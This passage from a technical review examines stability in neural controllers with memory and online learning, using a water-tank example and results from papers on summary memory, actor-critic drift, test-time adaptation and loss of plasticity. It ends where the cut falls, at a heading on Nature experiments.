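The best comparison of write rules is *Remember Less, Adapt Longer* by Wang, Xue and colleagues (2026). Their transformer, Recurrent Summary Memory, keeps exact records of up to 32 recent steps in a buffer and summarizes everything earlier in four vectors of 256 numbers each. When the buffer is full, the network replaces the summary with a new one computed from the old summary and the buffer, then clears the buffer. Reinforcement learning trains the whole network on reward, with no separate target for what the summary should contain.

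They used four tasks in which the policy has to remember something it can no longer observe:

- In Dark Key-to-Door, it searches an 8-by-8 room for a hidden key and door, in repeated attempts over 500 steps.
- In CountRecall, it watches 104 cards from four categories and reports how many of a given category have appeared.
- In MazeRunner, it has to reach three goals in order within 500 steps. The walls of the 15-by-15 maze are hidden, and so is the effect of each action.
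- In the T-Maze, a cue at the first step shows which way to turn at the end of a corridor 128 cells long.

Wang and colleagues compared the new design against a transformer with its full history, a GRU, a sliding window of 40 steps, and Memo, which adds four summary vectors to a growing store after each segment. They also tested two altered versions of the design, one that reset the summary after every segment and one that added each new summary to the old one. They trained each policy three times, for 8 million steps each time, and tested it on 256 new tasks per benchmark.

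At the training length, the write rule made little difference. The overwriting version reached 80% of the maze goals, the additive version 76%, and Memo 86%. The frozen policies then ran for 4,000 steps, eight times the training horizon, without having their memories cleared. The summary went through about 125 segments, compared with 16 in training. The table gives maze goals reached per 500 steps.

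| Memory | First 500 steps, one maze | Last 500 steps, one maze | Last 500, memory wiped at every attempt | Fourth of four mazes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| overwritten summary | 25.0 | 26.6 | 22.2 | 23.0 |
| additive summary | 20.8 | 5.0 | 21.2 | 0.4 |
| GRU | 17.6 | 19.1 | 15.7 | 16.1 |
| Memo | 19.5 | 1.8 | 22.2 | 2.0 |
| Memo, fixed segments | 18.5 | 2.8 | 18.7 | 2.9 |
| full history | 8.4 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
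| summary reset after every segment | 18.4 | 19.2 | 18.2 | 17.9 |

On the repeated maze, the additive summary ended up far worse than no lasting summary. Its vectors moved steadily in one direction, and their *norm* (length) grew to tens of times that of the overwritten summaries. After subtracting the average summary, Wang and colleagues found that the first and last summaries pointed in opposite directions, as they would if the memory had moved along a line. The overwritten summaries kept a steady norm and stayed similar throughout the run.

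In the repeated room, however, the additive version found about as many doors in the last 500 steps as the overwriting version (45.2 against 46.0), and both found more than the GRU (40.6) and full history (28.2). One relevant difference is that training in the room included repeated attempts, while each maze task in training allowed only one. Every maze attempt after the first was therefore new to all the policies, so the maze results combine a longer run with an unfamiliar kind of task.

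### What the bound covers

Wang and colleagues prove that the overwritten summary is bounded. The network's last stage before writing is a *layer normalisation*, which subtracts the mean of a vector's 256 entries and divides by their standard deviation. The result can never be longer than √256 = 16. Fixed weights then scale, shift and mix the entries, so there is a number ν that no written vector can exceed in length. If Z(b) is one of the summary's vectors after b writes, then

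- overwriting gives |Z(b)| ≤ ν, however many writes there have been;
- adding gives |Z(b)| ≤ |Z(0)| + bν.

The second bound allows growth but does not require it, because successive additions could cancel. Neither bound shows what the summary encodes or how the policy uses it.

The policy uses the summary. Given one from a different room, it went to that room's key position first far more often on its next attempt. Because the memory affects behaviour, drift in it could do damage.

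The wiping test shows whether the carried memory caused a decline. With wiping, the additive version's score in the last 500 steps rose from 5.0 to 21.2, and Memo's from 1.8 to 22.2, so the memory they carried between attempts caused their decline. The full-history transformer declined whether or not its memory was wiped, so its accumulated record cannot be the whole explanation. It also did badly in the first 500 steps, when its record was no longer than in training. The GRU and the overwritten summary did not decline.

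Wiping removes everything in the memory, so it can't separate the effect of the summary's size from the effects of its direction or content. Wang and colleagues therefore say that the measured drift is consistent with the additive version's failure but does not establish its cause. Rescaling the additive summary to a fixed norm during the run would test whether size alone causes the failure.

### Hidden states that return to a loop

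A recurrent state can be bounded and still wander within its range. In *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested whether this happens. They trained several kinds of recurrent policy on mazes and video games, using two very different training methods, and did not reset the memory between episodes. Once a policy had adapted to its task, its hidden state settled into a closed loop that repeated in every episode.

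A test of the loop's stability compared two copies of the system that differed by a tiny perturbation. It averaged the logarithm of the factor by which the gap between them grew at each step. A negative average means the copies converge. The averages were mostly negative for trained policies and positive for networks with random weights. The system also returned to its loop after larger disturbances to the hidden state or the surroundings.

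Training had thus produced a restoring force like the one that leakage adds by design to an adaptive law. The measurements come from policies that had already solved their task and were repeating it. They show that the memory of such a policy recovers from small disturbances, but a strong pull towards an old loop could be a disadvantage if the task changed.

### Safe gains that vary too fast

Even a memory that keeps the gain within a safe range can destabilise the loop if the gain changes quickly. For example, if a tank's pump has a lag of 0.19 seconds, the highest stable gain is 10.5. The table shows what happens to an oscillation in the tank's level under three ways of setting the gain.

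| Gain | Oscillation of the level |
|---|---|
| 4 throughout | halves every 0.8 s |
| 10 throughout | halves every 13 s |
| switches between 4 and 10 every 0.36 s | doubles about every 4 s |

Each gain lasts about a quarter of the level's oscillation cycle. The level oscillates in step with the switching, so the stronger and weaker corrections come at points in the cycle where together they add energy. A child pumps a swing the same way, by standing and crouching twice in each cycle. If each gain lasted ten seconds, the oscillation would die away.

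A memory can produce such rapid changes because its inputs come from the loop it controls. The size of an oscillating error peaks twice per cycle, so a gain that follows that size varies at twice the oscillation's frequency, which is the dangerous rate. Whether this variation adds energy to the oscillation or removes it depends on its timing. Boundedness rules out the tank's slow drift but not this instability.

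*Online Adaptive Policy Selection in Time-Varying Systems* (2022) shows, for a broad class of controllers, that a loop that is stable at every fixed setting stays stable when the settings vary slowly enough. The result guarantees that some positive limit on the rate of variation exists, but an engineer still has to work out its value for a particular plant.

### Stability theorems for controllers with memory

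The stability theorem in *Temporal Attention for Adaptive Control of Euler-Lagrange Systems with Unobservable Memory* (Cirrincione and Fagiolini, 2026) assumes such a speed limit. The paper's controller moves a robot arm whose friction depends on its recent motion through a state that no sensor measures. An attention network reads a short window of measurements and sets the gains of a conventional controller.

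The theorem assumes that the contents of the window, called the context, change no faster than some speed v. It also assumes that the network is *Lipschitz* with constant L, meaning that its output never changes by more than L times the change in its input. The gains then change no faster than Lv. A further assumption concerns a learned Lyapunov function V. At every state of the arm, there must be at least one permitted set of gains for which

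dV/dt + αV ≤ 0,

where α is a decay rate chosen in advance. If the network always outputs gains that satisfy this condition, or a safety layer moves its output to the nearest gains that do, V decays at least as fast as e^(−αt), and the tracking error at rate α/2.

The proof follows directly from the inequality and does not use the speed limit. A single function V must fall at every moment under whichever permitted gains are in use, so even rapid changes among them cannot make V rise. With the tank's slow pump, no such function can fall in every state under both gains, 4 and 10, because alternating between them makes the level diverge.

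The guarantee depends on the accuracy of the learned function and of its calculated rate of change. That rate depends on the arm's acceleration, which depends on the hidden friction, but the condition uses only measured quantities. In simulation, the network had a lower tracking error than a deeper transformer when the friction's memory lasted one or two seconds. When the memory lasted five seconds, the advantage disappeared, and four of ten training runs either diverged or produced a controller that ignored the arm's load. The longest window tested covered only one second.

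In *Stable Transformer-Actor-Critic Model Predictive Control* (2026), a transformer sets the cost parameters of a controller that plans ahead, and the stability argument requires those parameters to vary within bounds. Once the effect of different starting points has faded, a small difference between two input records must therefore lead to only a limited difference in the network's output.

Another approach is to certify performance by sampling. *Generalizable Optimal Control with Transformers*, by Bin Mohaya, AL-Sunni and colleagues (2026), does this for a transformer that reads a window of recent states and imitates optimal controllers for many linear plants. On a linear plant with a quadratic cost, the optimal cost is known exactly. Apart from a term for the final state, any other controller's extra cost equals a weighted sum of the squared differences between its commands and the optimal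 ones, so each simulated run gives an exact score.

For each of 28 systems, the threshold was the worst score in 200 runs. Counting how many of 1,000 new runs exceeded it showed, with 95% confidence, that the chance of exceeding the threshold was at most 3.1% for every system. On 20 systems the threshold was less than 10% above the optimal cost. On an inverted pendulum, which was not in the training set and needed a fine-tuned copy of the network, the threshold allowed an extra cost of 11 times the optimum.

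The certificate assumes that the controller measures the whole state without noise and that future plants come from the same distribution, with physical parameters within 10% of their nominal values. Each run lasted 500 steps, and the certificate does not cover the transformer beyond that. The additive summary would also have looked acceptable in a 500-step test. Bin Mohaya and colleagues also derive a region that the state can never leave, but they do not calculate its size for the 28 systems.

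### Memory beyond its training length

A classical adaptive law applies the same equation however long it runs. A learned controller's network is trained only on the memory states that occur within its training horizon, so its behaviour beyond that horizon depends on how it responds to states that did not occur in training.

*Extreme Length Generalization in a Compact Recurrent Architecture for One-Shot Exploration* (Thornton, Shey and Su, 2026) shows how late such a failure can appear. The networks kept a running total of random digits and reported its last digit, so guessing would be right 10% of the time. They were trained on sequences of 5 to 20 digits. On 200 digits, ten times the longest training length, a GRU averaged 96.8% accuracy. On two million digits, its accuracy was between 10% and 30%, although its state had never left the range from −1 to 1. The architecture proposed in the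 paper stayed at exactly 100% in six of ten training runs. Most of the research team works for the company that develops this architecture, and the task is artificial, but the GRU's result is a clear warning against extrapolating from a moderately long test.

Buitrago Ruiz and Gu (2025), in *Understanding and Improving Length Generalization in Recurrent Models*, attribute such failures to memory states that can occur in a long run but never occurred in training. To fix this, they start some training sequences from a random memory or from one left over from another sequence. About 500 extra training steps (0.1% of the original training) let models trained on sequences of 2,000 items work on sequences of 128,000.

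A sliding window can also fail in this way if the network labels each entry with its position counted from the start. In the study by Wang and colleagues, a network with a 40-step window reached 75% of the maze goals at the training length, but in runs of 4,000 steps it reached only 2.6 goals in the last 500. The window still held 40 steps, but the position labels had passed the largest value seen in training. LocoFormer's truncated cache guards against overly long records.

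### Old evidence after a change

When the plant changes, a memory that was correct becomes misleading. Wang and colleagues tested this by moving the key and door every 500 steps without signaling the change to the policy or clearing its memory. Training had never included such a change within a task.

| Policy | Later rooms with at least one door found | Doors per later room |
|---|---|---|
| overwritten summary | 34% | 9.4 |
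| summary reset after every segment | 72% | 1.9 |
| other memories that carried the old room | at most 15% | at most 1.9 |

The policy without a lasting summary was the best at finding the new door because nothing directed it to the old one, but it could not remember the new door for the next attempt. The policy with the overwritten summary failed to find the door in two-thirds of the new rooms. When it did find the door, it then repeated the route at nearly its usual rate. This suggests that old information biased its search, although the test does not show which information.

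*MOON* (2026) studies robots that follow spoken directions through a building. After a wrong turn, their policies tend to carry on when they should change course, so an alarm triggers a reset of the stored images. However, most of the harm remained when the researchers replaced those images with copies of the current view or with noise. Out-of-date content is therefore only part of the problem, and merely having a long history also affects the policy.

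A robot's small errors can also compound by entering the record its policy reads. Shah, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Retrieval in Visuomotor Policies for Long-Horizon Robot Control*, trained a household robot to use up to eight minutes of its past, including its own errors. Letting the policy read only the few most relevant entries at each step raised its success rate by nine percentage points. The survey *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (2026) lists as an open question when a network can learn to ignore old evidence and when such evidence unavoidably reduces performance.

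### Taking one's own actions as evidence

A memory usually records the controller's actions as well as its observations, and a network trained to imitate an expert can draw wrong conclusions from its own actions. Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) call this *self-delusion* in *Shaking the foundations*. In their simplest example, one of two boxes holds a prize and the other a frog. The expert knows where the prize is and always opens that box. A model trained on recordings of the expert, without being told the location, correctly learns that whichever box the expert opens contains the prize.

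Now the model has to choose, and because it has no information, it picks a box at random. If it then treats its own choice as it treated the expert's, it predicts with certainty that the box it picked holds the prize. The correct probability is still one half, because the model's choice, unlike the expert's, did not depend on where the prize was.

In Bayesian terms, let θ be the hidden fact, a the action and o the observation that follows. The two ways of updating are

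- for an expert's action: P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) P(a | θ) P(o | θ, a);
- for the model's own action: P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) P(o | θ, a).

The notation do(a) marks an action the model chose itself. The factor P(a | θ) drops out, so the model can learn from the effects of its action but not from having taken it.

A second example shows how the error builds up. A player chooses among five slot machines, one that pays out 75% of the time and four that pay out 25% of the time. The expert picks the best machine with probability 0.6 and each of the others with probability 0.1. A model that mistakes its own choice for evidence about which machine is best multiplies the odds in favour of the chosen machine by six. A losing play divides those odds by only three, so they still double. In two of the three runs that Ortega and colleagues print, the model settled on a wrong machine. With the correct update,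 it found the best one in all three.

This resembles the tank's additive memory, since every action adds evidence with a non-zero mean. But it occurs without any disturbance or modelling error. The model already predicts the expert perfectly, so more recordings of the expert would not help. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) describes a related shortcut in which copying part of the input solves the imitation problem exactly, so more data does not remove that shortcut either.

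For the tank, an expert who knows the pump's condition might use a gain of 10 for a new pump and 4 for a worn one. A transformer trained on the expert's records can identify the pump from the commands alone. If it starts with a strong command on a worn pump, its record resembles the expert's record with a new pump, which makes another strong command more likely. The resulting oscillation grows, which is evidence that the pump is not new, but the expert never let such an oscillation develop, so the training records contain nothing like it.

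Ortega and colleagues remove the delusion by letting the model act during training while an expert who knows the hidden fact supplies the correct action at each step. DAgger collects data the same way, but for a different reason. In *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models*, Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) prove that repeatedly retraining a model on its own actions and their outcomes eliminates the delusion in the limit, even without an expert. They also found that this reduced the delusion in simple games.

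The danger is greatest for controllers trained only on recordings, because reinforcement learning trains a policy on the results of its own actions. The danger is small where observations quickly reveal the hidden fact. In the tank, it depends on how clearly the level shows the pump's lag before the first few commands fill the memory.

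## Which classical instabilities reach controllers that keep updating their weights?

Gradient training always adds its corrections to the existing weights, whereas the memory of a network with fixed weights accumulates evidence only under some write rules. The weights of a continual learner therefore accumulate corrections and also determine its loop gain. The learner may drift into instability, as the adaptive tank did, depending on the signal that drives its updates.

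### An adaptive law beside an actor-critic update

Many continual learners use an *actor-critic* method, in which the actor is the policy network and the critic is the network that estimates long-run reward. Vitchutripop, Quarles and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Streaming Deep Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Continual Learning*, study the version closest to an adaptive law. It updates both networks after every time step and then discards the data:

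1. The controller acts in state s, which produces a reward r and a new state s′.
2. The algorithm computes the *temporal-difference error*, δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s). Here V is the critic's estimate, and γ is a number slightly below one that discounts later rewards. If V(s) is 10, the reward is 1, V(s′) is 11 and γ is 0.9, then δ is +0.9, so the step went better than the critic had estimated.
3. It changes the weights by αδz, where α is the step size and z is the *eligibility trace*, a fading sum of recent gradients. The trace measures how strongly each weight influenced the networks' recent outputs.

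Like the adaptive law, this rule multiplies an error by a sensitivity and adds the product to a stored parameter.

| Term | Model-reference adaptive law | Online actor-critic update |
|---|---|---|
| error signal | measured tracking error | temporal-difference error, which depends on the critic's own estimates |
| sensitivity | measured state x | gradients of the networks, summed over recent steps |
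| step size | constant g, sometimes normalised | learning rate, sometimes capped |
| parametrisation | linear in the gain, with an ideal gain K | nonlinear in the weights, usually with no exact ideal |
| guarantee | bounded gain and vanishing error, if the assumptions hold | none in general |

The stability proof for the adaptive law depends on both properties in the parametrisation row. The proof works because the adaptive law exactly cancels the term (k − K)x in the error equation. With a network f, the corresponding term is f(x, w) − f(x, W), where w is the current weights and W the ideal ones. The learner can compute only the slope of f at w, so its update cancels only the linear part of the difference. The remainder can have either sign and is roughly proportional to the square of the distance from w to W, so it is small near the ideal weights but can dominate far from them.

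The matching assumption also fails if no weights reproduce the reference model exactly, and the leftover error invalidates the proof just as the disturbance d did. Neural-Fly and similar controllers are linear in their parameters because they adjust only the coefficients of fixed features, but they still have this error.

A controller can be stable even when its stability proof no longer applies. An actor-critic learner clearly has two of the four ingredients of drift: a parameter that accumulates updates, and a path from that parameter to the loop gain. It also has the third, the absence of a restoring force, unless the designer or the reward supplies one. It is less clear whether it has the fourth, an update driven by an error that never vanishes. Noise keeps the temporal-difference error from settling at zero, but drift requires the whole update to have a non-zero average. The tank's update,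 gx², always pushes the gain up, whereas an actor's update can have either sign and averages zero where the critic is accurate and no small change of policy would raise the reward.

Large steps are a more immediate danger. Vitchutripop and colleagues warn that a single noisy temporal-difference error δ can change the weights enough to make the policy collapse. One of the optimisers they tested limits the step size α to at most 1/(κ·max(|δ|, 1)·S), where S is the sum of the absolute values in the trace and κ is a constant. The absolute changes to all the weights then add up to at most 1/κ per step, however large the error. This has the same effect as normalisation in adaptive control. It protects against one bad reading but doesn't stop many small changes in the same direction from accumulating.

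The tests of these methods used a simulated four-legged robot that had already learned to walk. After 500,000 steps in familiar conditions, one leg jammed, the floor became slippery or the goals moved. Online learning raised the success rate by up to 90% over the original policy, and the choice of optimiser strongly affected stability. On object-handling tasks, performance declined over time and recovery was limited. An online learner can therefore get worse as it runs, but these results don't establish that parameter drift was the cause.

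### The tank under gradient descent

The adaptive law for the tank came from a stability proof. A machine-learning engineer would more likely choose a cost, such as x²/2, and adjust the gain by gradient descent. With a steady inflow d, the level settles at x = d/k, so its sensitivity to the gain is dx/dk = −d/k². Gradient descent then gives

dk/dt = −gx(dx/dk) = gd²/k³,

and integrating gives

k⁴ = k(0)⁴ + 4gd²t.

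With g = d = 1 and a starting gain of 1, gradient descent raises the gain past 10 after 42 minutes and to the stability limit of 20 after about 11 hours (40,000 seconds). The adaptive law took about 45 minutes (2,670 seconds). Gradient descent is slower because the benefit of more gain shrinks as the gain rises, but it ends in the same instability.

Penalizing the pump's effort by adding a multiple of u² to the cost does not remedy this. Holding the level steady requires u = −d at any gain k, so the penalty contributes nothing to the gradient with respect to k.

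The failure comes from the sensitivity formula, which assumes that the level has settled and so contains no information about the pump's lag or the approaching oscillation. A learner that measured the long-run cost at different gains would get this information if something kept disturbing the level.

Suppose the inflow also fluctuates randomly, as white noise of intensity q. For the pump with two lags of m seconds, the variance of the level is

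q(2 + 3km) / [2k(2 − km)].

The variance becomes infinite at the stability limit, k = 2/m. The table uses m = 0.1 and a noise of q = 0.1, which would move an uncontrolled level by about 0.3 in one second.

| Gain | Squared offset from steady inflow | Variance from noise | Mean squared level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.040 | 0.023 | 0.063 |
| 10 | 0.010 | 0.025 | 0.035 |
| 15 | 0.004 | 0.043 | 0.048 |
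| 18 | 0.003 | 0.103 | 0.106 |
| 19 | 0.003 | 0.203 | 0.205 |

The mean squared level is lowest at a gain of about 10.5. A learner that compared measured costs would raise a gain below this value and lower one above it. If the pump's lag grew to 0.2 seconds, the best gain would fall to about 5.8 and the learner could lower its gain to match, which the plain adaptive law cannot do.

The formula-based learner responds to the same noise in the opposite way. Since d/k² equals x/k when the level has settled, the learner can compute its update from measurements as gx²/k. Noise enlarges x², so at a gain of 15 the update is more than ten times as large as without noise. Although both learners have the same cost function, one moves toward instability and the other away from it. Whether a learner shows the classical drift depends on what its update measures.

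Reinforcement learning usually estimates a policy's effect from observed rewards, which puts it closer to the safe case. That protection weakens as noise falls, because the best gain moves closer to the stability limit. It rises to about 14.6 when the noise intensity drops from 0.1 to 0.01, and to about 19.2 at 0.0001. The learner also has to measure costs over many oscillations, because a short measurement misses most of the slowly decaying swings near the limit.

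### Averaging and time-scale separation

The calculation for gradient descent treats the level as if it had already settled at the current gain. This is reasonable because at a gain of 10 an oscillation of the level halves every 0.6 seconds, while gradient descent changes the gain by only 0.01% per second. This difference in speed, called *time-scale separation*, lets engineers replace the update at each instant with its average over the plant's settled behaviour, a method called *averaging*.

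Kokotovic and colleagues used averaging to prove their result on slow drift. They considered parameters that adapt at a rate ε while the signals repeat with period T. Over one period, the parameters' deviation from their ideal values is multiplied by approximately

I − εTR,

where the matrix R is the average product of the signals and the plant's response to them. If every eigenvalue of R has a positive real part, the deviation shrinks. If any has a negative real part, it grows. The rate ε only scales the effect, which is why slower adaptation can only delay a divergence. Time-scale separation makes the outcome easier to predict, but it doesn't ensure a good outcome.

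The proof requires a plant that is stable when the parameters are held fixed, and signals that depend on neither the plant's state nor the parameters. In a feedback controller, the second condition holds only approximately, and only near one particular solution, because changing the controller changes the signals it learns from.

### When adaptation changes its own data

In November 2026 Galatolo and Lippi (2026), in *Autonomous Neural Adaptive Control as a Self-Consistent Transfer Operator*, analysed this feedback directly. Instead of following a single state, they follow its probability distribution μ, which gives the chance of finding the plant in each possible state. A *transfer operator* P advances this distribution by one step and depends on the controller's weights θ. Leaving out a fixed matrix that can rescale the updates, the plant and the learner evolve together as

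μ(n+1) = P(θ(n)) μ(n)

θ(n+1) = θ(n) − αG(μ(n), θ(n)),

where α is the learning rate and G is the gradient of the loss, averaged over the current distribution. The controller shapes the distribution, and the distribution determines how the controller changes.

An *adaptive equilibrium* is a pair (μ, θ) that neither equation changes. The formula-based tank learner has no equilibrium of this kind, because its average update is positive at every gain. Where an equilibrium exists, the theorem guarantees that the distribution and the weights both converge to it exponentially from nearby starting points if

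- the distribution and the average gradient respond smoothly to small changes in the weights;
- with the weights held at their equilibrium values, any disturbance to the distribution dies away exponentially;
- every eigenvalue of a matrix J has a positive real part; and
- the learning rate is small enough.

The matrix J measures how the average gradient changes when the weights change. It is the sum of a direct effect, calculated with the data held fixed, and an indirect effect, which arises because the new weights produce different data. For a small learning rate α, each slow component of the error is multiplied at every step by about 1 − αλ, where λ is an eigenvalue of J, so the time to converge is proportional to 1/α. J plays the same role as R in the older result, but it includes the learner's influence on its own data.

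Galatolo and Lippi verified these conditions for a version of Lippi's stiffening joint. A fixed controller handles the linear part of the motion, and the learner adjusts the coefficients of 1, x, x² and x³ to cancel the cubic stiffness. In one experiment, they removed the x³ term so that the learner could not cancel the stiffness exactly. The calculated convergence rate of the linear coefficient was proportional to 0.150 with fixed data and to 0.365 with the indirect effect included. The simulated learner converged at the faster rate. The theorem does not guarantee that this feedback helps in general.

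Other simulations show how the learner can run into trouble:

- **Weak excitation.** With noise of 0.18 the slowest component of the error needed about 2,300 steps to shrink substantially. With noise of 0.10 it needed about 78,000, because the joint rarely moved far enough to reveal its stiffness. After 40,000 steps the cubic coefficient had reached only 0.054, when the correct value was 0.15.
- **A change at deployment.** A compensator trained alongside a stiff controller destabilised the joint when a softer controller replaced it. With the weights frozen, the joint left its target and settled near 1.4 or −1.4. Online learning brought it back.
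- **Large learning rates.** In another run, the equilibrium lost stability at a learning rate of about 2.0. Up to about 2.19, the weights alternated between two sets of values while the joint stayed close to its target. Beyond that, the learner had cancelled too much of the fixed controller's correction, and the joint swung across its whole range.

In the last result, the weights were already oscillating while the joint's position looked normal, so monitoring only the plant can miss an instability. This instability also differs from the tank's in that lowering the learning rate eliminates it, whereas in the tank a lower rate only postpones the failure.

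The theorem uses exact averages, while a real learner works from a limited number of noisy samples. In the simulations, sampling noise left a small permanent error in the weights but did not prevent convergence. The worked example adjusts only the coefficients of fixed features. A network that adapted all 25 of its weights also converged in simulation, but there is no proof for that case. The results do not cover actor-critic learners, stored past data, changing targets or projection that is limiting the weights. The example also confines the joint between two reflecting walls, so even a destabilising controller produces a steady distribution of states, whereas a real machine might break before reaching one.

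### A frozen critic as the error signal

A deployed robot often has no reward to learn from, because the reward used in training depended on quantities that only the simulator could measure. *Efficient Test-Time Adaptation For Robot Policies* (Alfarra, Mazzaglia and colleagues, October 2026) uses the critic left over from training instead. It freezes the critic and adjusts the actor's weights to raise the value the critic assigns to the actor's commands. Every 128 steps, it makes one small update from a store of recent observations.

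The simplest version maximises the critic's estimate. This estimate may be wrong and overconfident in situations missing from the critic's training, so the actor can end up exploiting the critic's errors. Alfarra and colleagues report that under severe shifts this can make the updates too sharp and the robot's behaviour brittle. In their improved method, TEMPO, the critic outputs a probability distribution over possible values, and the method rewards the actor for commands where this distribution is wide, which counteracts overconfidence. TEMPO also keeps the observations with the lowest estimated values, so that it learns mainly from difficult moments.

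They tested both versions on a simulated four-legged Unitree Go2 with a weight on its body or leg, on slippery or rocky ground. Over eight such combinations, the average reward was 11.2 without adaptation, 12.5 with simple maximisation and 14.1 with TEMPO. Simple maximisation gained less than TEMPO on average, but it did not collapse, and it beat no adaptation in all eight combinations. The same policy earned 25.6 on flat ground with no added weight, so TEMPO recovered about a fifth of the reward lost in the harder conditions.

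TEMPO also improved a policy that already used Rapid Motor Adaptation, which estimates conditions from recent history. That policy had trained with loads of at most 1 kg on the body and was tested with 5 to 10 kg. Updating the weights can therefore improve control beyond what a memory trained on a narrower range provides.

On a physical Go2 with extra weight on two legs, four minutes of adaptation raised the average score over five walking commands from 89.8 to 98.7, out of a possible 150. In simulation, the researchers made conditions steadily harder and then returned the robot to flat ground. It immediately walked as well as it did with the original policy, so they observed no forgetting.

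Four minutes is too short to test for slow drift. At 50 steps a second, the robot could make fewer than 100 updates in that time. With the learning rate used in simulation, each update moves a weight by about 0.000005, so no weight could have moved much more than 0.0005. At that rate, a weight moving steadily in one direction would take about 14 hours to change by 0.1. The tank under gradient descent would also pass a four-minute test, with its gain at 5.6 and its error still falling.

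The simulated tests ran longer, but in TEMPO the weights stop moving only when they reach a maximum of the critic's estimate. Alfarra and colleagues added a pull towards the original policy to the simple version, much like leakage in an adaptive law. The reward fell as the pull got stronger, from 16.8 to 15.6 with a 4 kg load on the leg.

Stopping where the critic's estimate is highest may also be unsafe. For a critic trained on the noisy tank with a new pump, the estimate would peak at a gain of about 10.5. If the pump's lag then grew to 0.2 seconds, the loop would be unstable above 10, but the frozen critic's estimate would still peak at 10.5. A learner that measured the real cost would move towards 5.8. A frozen critic can help the actor handle unfamiliar states, but its estimates are based on the dynamics it was trained on.

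### Critics that keep learning

Training the critic on real rewards would correct such outdated estimates, but it creates another feedback loop. The temporal-difference error compares the critic's estimate for one state with its estimate for the next, so an error in one can spread to the other. Using one estimate to train another is called *bootstrapping*.

*Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2026) studies errors in value estimates when policies are trained only on recorded data. If the data contain few examples of an action, a critic may estimate its value far too high or far too low. An actor that picks the action with the highest estimate tends to pick overestimated ones, and bootstrapping then spreads the errors to other states. The usual remedy is to penalise actions that are missing from the data, but this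 also discourages useful ones.

Their alternative is to rely less on the critic. If the training target adds up rewards over H steps before using the critic's estimate, that estimate is multiplied by γ to the power H. With γ = 0.99, its weight is 0.99 after one step, 0.37 after 100 and less than 0.01 after 500. They used a learned model of the plant to predict the intermediate rewards, regularly 64 to 512 steps ahead. Shorter predictions led to severe overestimation. But errors in the learned model compound as predictions get longer, so they stopped each prediction when the model became too uncertain.

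Feedback inside the learning algorithm can also diverge, even when the plant does not contribute. Ali, Rehman and colleagues (2026) encountered this while developing the controller for hotel cooling valves described in *From Data to Valves*. Their network normalised its memory and then multiplied it by an adjustable scale. The critic's gradients increased the scale, the larger scale increased the gradients, and training diverged, so they removed the scale. Their learner now trains every night on the day's recordings, and a check compares the critic's estimates with the returns that followed. If the average difference is too large, the system ignores the critic's evaluation of the new version.

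Most experiments regularly return the robot to a starting position, which can hide another weakness. *Learning Without Time-Based Embodiment Resets in Soft-Actor Critic* (2025) reports that without these resets, the critic could cause the robot to explore poorly, and learning became much slower or failed. Normalising the critic's internal signals and adjusting the amount of exploration recovered the lost performance. A tank or a factory process runs without such resets, so a learner that works well in short episodes may behave differently there.

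### Evidence from long runs

Testing for slow drift would require a controller that keeps updating its weights for weeks or months while engineers measure its stability margin. No published experiment appears to have done this with a neural network in a fast feedback loop on a real machine. *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (2026) reviews simulated test environments that run without a break. It finds that the evaluations of two of them mainly show that the problem remains difficult, and do not demonstrate stability.

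The longest real trials have been in buildings, but a survey cited in *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (2026) found that only 11% of studies of reinforcement learning for buildings had tested it in a real one. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* explains that in the three-month trials by DeepMind, Google and Trane, the learned system only chose targets for the existing controllers and handed control back when it found no safe action. Those controllers' gains did not depend on the network's weights, so the trials provide little evidence about the kind of drift that destabilised the tank.

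*Comparative Field Deployment of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control* (Mulayim, Pergantis and colleagues, 2025) reports a month-long test of a learning controller that adjusted a heat pump's thermostat setting in an occupied house. The controller used 20.9% less energy than a constant setting (95% confidence interval 2.6% to 38.3%), and the occupants reported discomfort three times. It updated a physical model of the house every day, but one of the model's parameters drifted to negative values and most did not converge. The controller did not deliberately vary its commands to gather information, so these failures look like the classical problem of weak excitation. They did not destabilise the heating, but here too the learner only chose a target for another controller to follow.

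The hotel system of Ali and colleagues includes a small network that predicts temperatures and updates its weights every five minutes. On 18 months of data, it learned from random starting weights within a week and needed no separate retraining. Its average error was between 0.11 and 0.39 °C, depending on the equipment. The predictions did not influence the recorded temperatures, so the test contained no feedback through the building. The learned valve controller can affect the loop gain directly, but so far it has run on 104 units with its commands recorded and not carried out.

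## Why can a network that keeps training lose the ability to learn?

A continual learner can fail even if its loop never becomes unstable. After long training on changing data, a neural network may learn new data more slowly, or less well, than a newly initialised network of the same design. Researchers call this *loss of plasticity*. *Disentangling the Causes of Plasticity Loss in Neural Networks* (Lyle, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) defines a network as having lost plasticity if it cannot optimise its objective as effectively as a randomly initialised one. The loss may be temporary. *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that other researchers use the term for a decline in how well a network generalises.

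Frozen policies and in-context adapters do not train in operation, so only continual learners can lose plasticity there.

### Telling it apart from other failures

Three other failures can look similar. The table shows each one in a version of the tank where a network sets the pump's gain and keeps training.

| Failure | What happens in the tank | How to test for it |
|---|---|---|
| loss of plasticity | the pump wears out and the network cannot learn the lower gain | train a new network on the same data and compare |
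| forgetting | after months with a worn pump, the network no longer has the right gain for a new one | return to the old conditions with training switched off |
| parameter drift | a steady inflow keeps pushing the gain up | hold conditions constant and watch whether the gain keeps moving |
| policy collapse | control of the level gets much worse during training and stays bad | compare performance with its earlier peak |

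Any of the other three failures can cause policy collapse. A network may forget a task but relearn it quickly, or lose plasticity while still remembering its old task perfectly. The robot that walked normally on flat ground after adapting with TEMPO showed no forgetting, but that test did not measure plasticity.

Loss of plasticity is also hard to notice. While the pump stays the same, the network has little to learn and the level stays where it should, so the problem appears only when the pump changes.

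### The *Nature* experiments

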